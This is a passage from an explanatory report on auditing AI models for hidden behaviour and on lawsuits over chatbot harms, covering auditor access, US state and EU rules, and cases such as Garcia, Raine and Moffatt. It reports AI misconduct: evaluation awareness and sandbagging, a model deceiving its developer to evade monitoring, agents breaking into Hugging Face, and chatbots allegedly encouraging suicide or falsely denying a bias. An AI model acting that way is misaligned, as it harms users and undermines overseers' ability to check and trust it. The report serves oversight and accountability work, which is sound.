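The auditor should record the same details for her tests, along with the prompts and scoring rules. She can then compare the two records to check whether she tested the version that caused the harm. If that version still exists, she can run the original conversation many times with and without the suspected cause, as the claim about a single output requires. If she can test only the current version, she also needs evidence that no relevant part of the system has changed since the harm.

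## Who carries out audits and what they may see

An auditor needs the developer's and deployer's records to find out which version of the travel assistant a family used, or whether the assistant's training data favoured Halden Hotels. Some people see this as a reason to let developers audit their own models. Others think a company should not carry out an audit when it has money at stake in the result.

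### The case for each kind of auditor

A developer has the weights, the training data, the logs and the staff who made the decisions. Anthropic's researchers could search the training data to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages, while an outsider with a chat window could only have described the switching. A developer can also retrain a model without the suspect data before anyone outside the company uses it. Keeping audits in-house also reduces the risk of someone stealing the weights, which would let them train the safeguards away.

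Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies heavily on evidence of this kind. The company argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment (aims or tendencies contrary to what the developer intended). It bases this on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, on how it trained these models, and on an alignment assessment, which tests for unwanted behaviour. An outsider could repeat many of the tests but would struggle to judge the training without the company's help.

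The argument for outside auditors is that a serious finding can delay a product and cost the developer a lot of money, and even honest staff must choose which tests to run and which results to emphasise. In Slater and colleagues' experiment, the scores depended heavily on the auditor model and its briefing, so a developer that chooses both can strongly influence the result. An internal audit is also poorly suited to behaviour the company chose deliberately. If managers had decided that the travel assistant should favour Halden, their own auditors might not regard this as a fault, or might not be free to report it. If an employee had secretly trained the preference into the model, that employee might be one of the auditors.

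Developers can reply that outside auditors have conflicts of interest too, because the company usually chooses them, pays them and decides what they see. Developers also sometimes publish unfavourable conclusions about themselves. In the system card (the safety document published with a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. But readers can't tell from such admissions what else the company found.

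A developer's main advantage in auditing its own model is access, which it can share with outside auditors, but it cannot make itself independent. This is a reason to prefer outside auditors, but only if they receive that access. The developer would still need to run its own audits because it can find and fix faults much earlier.

### What Anthropic and outsiders tested in Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's most comprehensive alignment test, an automated behavioural audit that puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far and was much less likely than recent models to overstep its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios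 modelled on real incidents, though it says the testing still has limits.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports more mixed results. In programming and computer-use tests without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It also agreed most often to help with legitimate security work. In longer conversations, it handled the subject of biological weapons better than before, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. These tests check for known kinds of failure. The behavioural audit covers a wider range of behaviour, but like Petri it can find only what its scenarios bring out.

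Outside evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before its release. They included Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models. According to the system card, external testing supported Anthropic's conclusion that the model is far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. That conclusion is about the model's abilities and does not establish whether it has hidden behaviour.

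For misalignment risk, the system card refers to the August report, which Anthropic wrote before it released Opus 5.5. In that report, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but that review can hardly count as independent.

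METR reviewed the part of the report on misalignment, but its review appeared on 20 October, four weeks after the release of Opus 5.5. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

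A reviewer in this position can point out a weak argument or a missing control, but she cannot read the transcripts behind a result or notice a worrying test that Anthropic left out. Her review is therefore much more useful as a check on the company's reasoning than as evidence about the models.

OpenAI also gives outsiders specific questions to examine. Its system card for GPT-5.5 lists cybersecurity evaluations by the company Irregular and by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined sandbagging. Apollo's evaluation is the closest of these to a search for hidden behaviour, although it knew in advance which behaviour it was looking for.

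### What each level of access allows

An outsider's conclusions depend heavily on what the company provides:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Hold conversations, vary one detail at a time and compare products | Whether the cause is the model or the system prompt |
| Developer interface | Run thousands of prompts and, if the company permits it, prefill answers or read token probabilities | Behaviour that none of her prompts triggers |
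| Fine-tuning service | Train a copy on examples and test how its answers change | What changed inside the model |
| Activations | Use lenses, probes and natural language autoencoders | Which training examples caused a tendency |
| Weights | Attach an introspection adapter, steer the model or compare it with an earlier version | Why the developer trained it that way |
| Training data and reward scores | Search for examples that would explain a tendency | Whether somebody included them deliberately |
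| Staff and internal records | Ask about decisions, and read system prompts and version histories | Events that nobody recorded or will admit to |

A fine-tuning service is a compromise that lets the customer train a copy of the model while the weights stay on the company's computers. It may still be too restrictive for some audits. Kane and colleagues' method, for example, requires control over which parameters change during training, which a commercial service may not offer.

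The levels don't form a strict order of usefulness. In the audit of the model that puts chocolate into recipes, searching the pre-training text worked far better than examining the model's internals. An outside auditor who could have access to only one of these would sometimes do better with the pre-training data.

Access to staff matters most when the behaviour was deliberate. An auditor who finds a line about Halden in the system prompt knows the immediate cause, but she would have to interview people or read their messages to learn whether the chain had paid for it. She may also need to ask whether the prompt has other versions, since a company could show her a harmless one.

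A developer can reasonably object to handing over weights and data on security grounds, but it can let the auditor work on its premises or run the auditor's programs on its own machines. Brundage and colleagues propose several levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Without such a scale, a company could use the term "independent audit" for both a week of chatting with a model and a year of work inside the company.

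### What Illinois will require from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest developers to undergo outside audits. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had pushed for more than the two earlier state laws on frontier models ended up including, and the 2028 date allows time to build auditing expertise.

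To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who cannot take notes will find it harder to compare hundreds of transcripts or have a colleague check her analysis.

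The audit is also limited to whether the developer has followed its framework and the Act's other rules on managing and disclosing catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, serious unsupervised conduct such as a cyberattack, or a model that evades control. The auditor doesn't have to investigate the model, so a developer could pass without anyone outside the company searching for hidden behaviour.

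The Act may still lead to such searches indirectly. A company must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. If the company promises there to let outsiders test for this, the auditor can check whether it did. A company that fails to arrange the audit or follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The fine alone is unlikely to do much to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

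### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate the auditors more than the developers. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider the organizations' expertise, methods and handling of conflicts of interest. A press release from the California State Senate calls the framework voluntary. No company has to hire one of these organizations, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline the audit.

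AB 1405 is stricter about who may sell an audit. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date an unregistered auditor may not offer or conduct a covered audit. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Like the Illinois audit, it could be thorough without including a search for hidden behaviour.

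Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had significant responsibility for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could still hope for an offer soon after signing a favourable report.

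The required contents of the report are more helpful. The auditor must describe what she did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access she had. A reader could then tell whether she found no problem in the training data or never saw the data.

### The European Commission's power to test a model

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to examine the model itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It may evaluate such a model if the documents it has requested from the provider do not show whether the provider complies with the Act. It may also investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

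Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can request access through the model's API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's article on evaluations doesn't mention activations or training data. "Technical means" seems broad enough to include activations, but a provider might dispute this.

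These powers avoid one weakness of the American laws, because the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. But the Commission doesn't have to evaluate a model, while the Illinois audit must take place every year. A Commission evaluation or an Illinois audit would probably not cover a small, unreported preference for one hotel chain.

### Voluntary commitments in September 2026

Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace frontier AI development. He proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company instead of testing its finished product from a distance. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

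Evaluators embedded at a developer could have much of the access that its own staff have, since they might see a model during training and speak to the people responsible for it. They may also grow close to those people, or hesitate to publish something that could end the arrangement. How useful a developer's commitment to embed evaluators is will depend on whether they can choose their own tests and publish without the company's permission.

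Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to METR's October review before Anthropic announced its new terms in "An update on independent evaluators", and they did not have the access that post describes. The review therefore does not show how the new terms work. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that hires a weak auditor, or none, would face public criticism but no penalty under its terms.

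### Reporting a flaw from outside

Users and independent researchers also find faults without an invitation from the developer. Suppose a customer suspects that the travel assistant favours Halden and writes a program to send it 200 pairs of requests, one in each pair for a trip with children and the other for a trip without. If the deployer's terms of service forbid automated requests, the deployer could close her account or threaten legal action, so she may decide not to publish the result.

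Software companies have dealt with a similar problem by offering safe harbours, which are promises not to pursue people who look for security flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue for similar protection for people who test general-purpose AI. They also propose a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre to pass reports on to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. Such a centre would be useful for hidden behaviour because many products run on the same model, and a customer may not know which company trained it.

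The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains a limited safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to take legal action against independent external evaluators over their testing if the evaluators meet certain conditions. For example, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse confidential user data, and they must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. The chapter concerns systemic risks from the most capable models, so a customer who tests a travel assistant out of curiosity probably can't rely on the safe harbour.

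Illinois mainly protects people inside the companies. If employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities, the developer may not retaliate against them, provided they had reasonable cause to believe the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law. None of these provisions protects outside researchers from losing their accounts.

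Members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents to the state of California. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. It will also let anyone report misconduct by a registered auditor, and AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees if they do so. Such reports could expose a careless audit, but this process isn't for reporting faulty models.

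### Whether an affected person can read the report

Illinois comes closest to giving an affected person the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state authorities are exempt from freedom of information requests, as are reports of critical safety incidents. The Act gives individuals no right to sue over violations, but it leaves their existing legal rights intact.

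The family with the overpriced room could therefore read the report, but would probably learn only whether the developer had followed its plan for catastrophic risks. The Act gives them no right to see the unredacted version or to ask the auditor to examine their conversation.

The European AI Act does not entitle an affected person to a copy of the Commission's evaluation, and it requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The designated organisations in California must send the state annual reports on their standards and methods, but SB 813 does not require them to publish their findings about particular models. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to show it to anyone else. However, the auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, so the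 evidence should still exist if a court later orders somebody to produce it.

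## Recourse through the courts

A court can order a company to hand over records that an outside auditor can only ask for. In an American civil case, this happens during discovery, when each side must produce relevant documents and its witnesses must answer questions under oath. If the family with the overpriced hotel room reached discovery, its lawyers could demand the travel assistant's system prompt, the logs of the conversation and any messages about Halden Hotels.

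People who see lawsuits as the main remedy also point out that companies seldom pay unless forced to. Only 6% of the incidents Xiao and colleagues examined involved any mention of compensation. A company that expects to pay for what its model does has a financial reason to look for hidden behaviour before release, even where no law requires an audit.

To get any of this, a plaintiff must fit generated text into legal rules that developed mostly around physical goods, professional advice and newspapers.

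### What a plaintiff must prove

Negligence is the most general claim. The plaintiff must show that the company had a duty to take care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. A language model can't be legally negligent, so she has to show that people at the company were careless, for example by releasing the model after too little testing or ignoring reports of a problem. Evidence that the company knew the model tended to behave harmfully is therefore very valuable to her. She may also be able to rely on negligence per se if the company broke a law intended to prevent this kind of harm.

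A plaintiff who claims a design defect under strict liability does not have to prove that anybody was careless. In California, she can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the harm, in which case the company must prove that the benefits of the design outweigh the risks. With a chatbot, she has to identify a design choice, such as training that rewards agreement with the user, and connect it to the text that harmed her. One bad answer probably won't be enough, because every language model produces some bad answers.

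A plaintiff who claims failure to warn must show that the company did not adequately warn of a danger it knew or should have known about, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. Users can't be expected to know about hidden behaviour, which helps the plaintiff, but the company may reply that it didn't know about the behaviour either.

These claims mainly concern physical injury and property damage. A family whose only loss was that it paid too much for a room would normally need another basis for suing, such as misrepresentation or a consumer protection law against deceptive business practices.

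### The *Garcia* ruling and settlement

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not determine whether the app harmed Sewell.

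Conway dismissed only one of the claims:

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | May proceed | The app counts as a product for claims about its design |
| Negligence | May proceed | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | May proceed | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers |
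| Deceptive trade practices | May proceed | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | May proceed | Access to the app may not have been adequate payment for Sewell's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough and was not directed at Garcia |

The defendants had argued that Character.AI is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and Conway cited earlier cases about violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons. But some courts distinguish an app from the content it delivers. Garcia complained about what the characters wrote to her son, and also that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway allowed the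 product claims so far as they arose from defects like these rather than from ideas or expressions within the app.

This distinction is harder to apply to hidden behaviour. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a tendency to encourage delusions shows up only as text, even though training produced it. A plaintiff could call the tendency a defect, while the company could call each answer expression. If an auditor traced the tendency to a particular reward or set of training examples, the plaintiff could point to a design decision behind the text.

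Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. A component supplier can be liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier participates substantially in building it into the finished product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model underlying Character.AI was initially built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without computing services Google later provided. Many deployers use another company's model, so people harmed by their chatbots may make similar arguments against the model's developer.

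Garcia also alleged that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, a theory that requires actual knowledge. Conway accepted that Google's internal research on the dangers of such models, as Garcia described it, could support an inference that the company knew. A developer's own audit could be used against it in the same way. That risk might discourage companies from looking for faults, although a company that avoids looking can still be liable for negligence if it should have known about them.

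In January 2026, before the case reached trial, the parties told the court that they had settled in principle. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. Dawn reported that the terms were undisclosed and still needed court approval.

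*Garcia* is thus a ruling on what a plaintiff may try to prove. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman suggests that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope about how these lawsuits will end. He also considers the opposite possibility, that lawsuits could destroy the AI industry.

### Families and individuals against OpenAI

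Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims of design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility.

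In February 2026 the Superior Court of California coordinated the Raines' case with others filed in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so that one court can deal with the questions they share (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which described eight of the 12 cases. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of the complaints alleged negligence per se, claiming that OpenAI had violated California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

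Coordinating the claims does not establish that they are sound. In May 2026, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed several questions that the courts had yet to settle, including whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service". New cases were still being filed in October, when the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) brought three suits that it expected to be added to the proceeding.

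One of these concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to their psychosis, from which they are recovering. All three accounts come from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and no trial has tested them.

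*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists two more private suits from the same week. In one, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. In the other, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April for insufficient evidence, so Gates will have to establish facts that the criminal case did not.

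### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other users that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

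A consumer protection case of this kind may suit hidden behaviour better than an injury claim. The state compares what the company told the public with how the product behaves, and if it seeks only penalties, it generally doesn't have to trace an injury to a particular conversation. An audit that contradicts a company's safety claims would be directly relevant. The states already cite OpenAI's own reports on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

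The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). They also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. An audit that finds no problems proves little, so it is not obvious how a judge would decide whether OpenAI had met that condition. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it has introduced protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

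A person harmed by ChatGPT doesn't control a state's lawsuit and may receive nothing from it. The state can ask for changes that protect everyone, but people like the Raines still need their own case to get compensation.

### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, including through court judgments. Character.AI's makers argued that the amendment bars all such claims because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway held that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, speech expresses something, and the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together do so.

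The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) by FIRE, a free speech organisation, criticises this reasoning. It argues that developers make expressive decisions when they code, train and fine-tune a model, and that the output carries their expression. This argument seems strongest for behaviour that the developer chose. A tendency that nobody at the company intended or even knew about is hard to describe as the developer's message. The argument about users' rights does not have this weakness, because people can have a right to receive text regardless of whether anyone intended it.

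A widow whose husband died in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is fighting the same defence. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the shooting, and she told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many claims over what their users post. A chatbot's developer has a weaker case, because its own model generates the text. The developer could answer that the model draws on other people's writing and responds to the user's prompt. Conway's ruling does not address Section 230. National Law Review considers the defence very unlikely to succeed.

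The closest guidance comes from a social media case. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) describes a June 2026 order in which a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. The judge rejected both defences because there was enough evidence that design features had harmed the child regardless of the content. Meta expects to win on appeal, so this distinction between design and content may not survive. It is also less useful for chatbots, because the harmful feature and the content may be the same words.

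### Misuse, causation and other people's crimes

In its court filing in *Raine*, OpenAI blames the boy's misuse of ChatGPT, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI also cites its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid use of the service for self-harm. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse completely defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, though lesser fault by the user can reduce the damages. The Raines can argue that a distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot is foreseeable.

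Causation may be the harder problem. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed substantially to the harm. In the earlier hotel example, the assistant's preference accounted for either 75% or 33% of its Halden recommendations to families, depending on how often a comparable model recommended the chain. Only the first figure is above one half, and courts are often reluctant to decide an individual case on statistics alone. When somebody has died, no comparable experiment is possible, because nobody can rerun months of the person's life with a different chatbot.

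Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT devised a plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and dismissed her symptoms as she followed it. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026), the complaint reports that the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy and that she had a low concentration of the medicine in her body. These findings are consistent with the parents' account but do not prove that the chatbot caused her death, because they do not show what she would have done if it had kept telling her to consult a doctor, as it did at first.

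One conversation can raise several causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and the representatives of both estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI argued that the suit for his estate should not continue in federal court alongside his mother's in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death by encouraging violence towards others is a different question from whether it caused the son's by encouraging self-harm, and he left both undecided.

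When a user harms someone else, the company can also argue that the user was responsible for the crime. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also denies liability for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended several complaints, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

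Survivors and families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada have sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, where psychotherapists can have a duty to act on a patient's credible threats of violence. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI says this standard should not apply to it. A therapist knows one patient well, while a chatbot's developer receives a huge number of conversations that no employee reads. But the developer can scan all of them automatically, and the argument for a duty is stronger if its systems flagged the threat.

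### Terms of service

Companies also rely on the terms users accept when they open an account, which may limit damages, disclaim accuracy or send disputes to private arbitration. These terms are weakest against children and people who never used the product. In *Garcia*, the mother disavowed any contract her son had entered into as a minor, and Conway let the related claim for unjust enrichment continue. Soelberg's mother was harmed by someone else's conversations, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that she had agreed to its terms.

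An adult who sues over a chatbot's bad advice has a weaker case, but a disclaimer does not automatically defeat the claim, as a Canadian case against an airline showed.

### False statements about a person or to a customer

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

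The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. Air Canada also referred to its contractual terms but did not produce the relevant part.

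This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. It is still a useful model for someone misled by a deployer's chatbot, because Moffatt didn't have to explain how the software worked or who had built it. He had a screenshot of the answer and could compare it with the written policy. The family in the travel example might do best to rely on the assistant's denial that it favoured any chain ("No, I just look for what suits you"), because an audit could prove that statement false, whereas the recommendation itself is a matter of opinion.

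A person who sues for defamation in the United States generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and that the defendant was at fault. A private person must usually prove at least negligence. A public figure must prove actual malice, which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

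The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights, and it produced an invented complaint accusing Walters of embezzlement. Radio Ink's *Georgia Judge Dismisses Salem Host's AI Defamation Case* (2025) reports that Walters cited OpenAI's warnings about inaccurate answers as evidence that it knew the risks. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which means the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. She held that Walters had proved neither negligence nor actual malice.

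The warnings helped OpenAI more than Walters. Cason reasoned that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him of errors and he soon established that the accusation was false. Walters also had no damages to recover. A plaintiff whose employer believed the accusation and dismissed him would have a stronger case on both points. He would still have to prove fault, and a company that knows its model sometimes invents crimes does not necessarily know that a particular accusation is false. If he had told the company about the error and the model kept repeating it, he could argue that the company knew the accusation was false.

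### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, defines software as a product, while American courts are still debating whether it is one. The directive's recitals include AI systems. A developer is liable for a defect without any proof of carelessness. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring them under the new ones.

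The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the directive allows a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. European courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure than American ones.

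The directive also requires courts to presume part of her case in some circumstances. A court must presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements that protect against the risk in question, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

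A further presumption seems designed for cases such as those involving language models. If the claimant still finds it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, she needs to show only that it is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption. An audit that found the suspected tendency in the same version of the model could provide the evidence of likelihood, even if the auditor could not explain what caused the tendency.

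The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It does not by itself cover purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination. Bowen Wan's parents could bring their type of claim under it, but a family with an expensive hotel room could not. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal could claim only if the accusation caused him a medically recognised psychological injury.

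Companies may also dispute whether the directive covers generated text. According to its recitals, information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the contents of an e-book. A developer could argue that harmful advice is information too. The claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice. The directive does not explicitly resolve this. It does prevent companies from excluding their liability through terms of service.

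A claimant also needs to know whether her country has adopted the rules, because a private person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025, for example, but claimants cannot rely on it until it becomes law. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the national measures each member state has reported.

The European Commission had proposed another directive, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to cover some of the remaining cases. It concerned claims based on fault, including claims over discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights, and would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, and that the output had harmed her,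 the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output.

That presumption would have made it easier to connect a company's carelessness with a particular answer. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the EU's legislators to agree. People with claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore still depend on national rules, which vary.

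### Delay, cost and secrecy

The main objection to relying on lawsuits is that most affected people will never win one. Walters waited nearly two years and received nothing. Injury cases require lawyers and expert witnesses, and the company can usually afford more of both. A change to the system may also come too late. Tech Justice Law's cases concern the design of GPT-4o, but OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten days after the court ordered the earlier cases to be coordinated.

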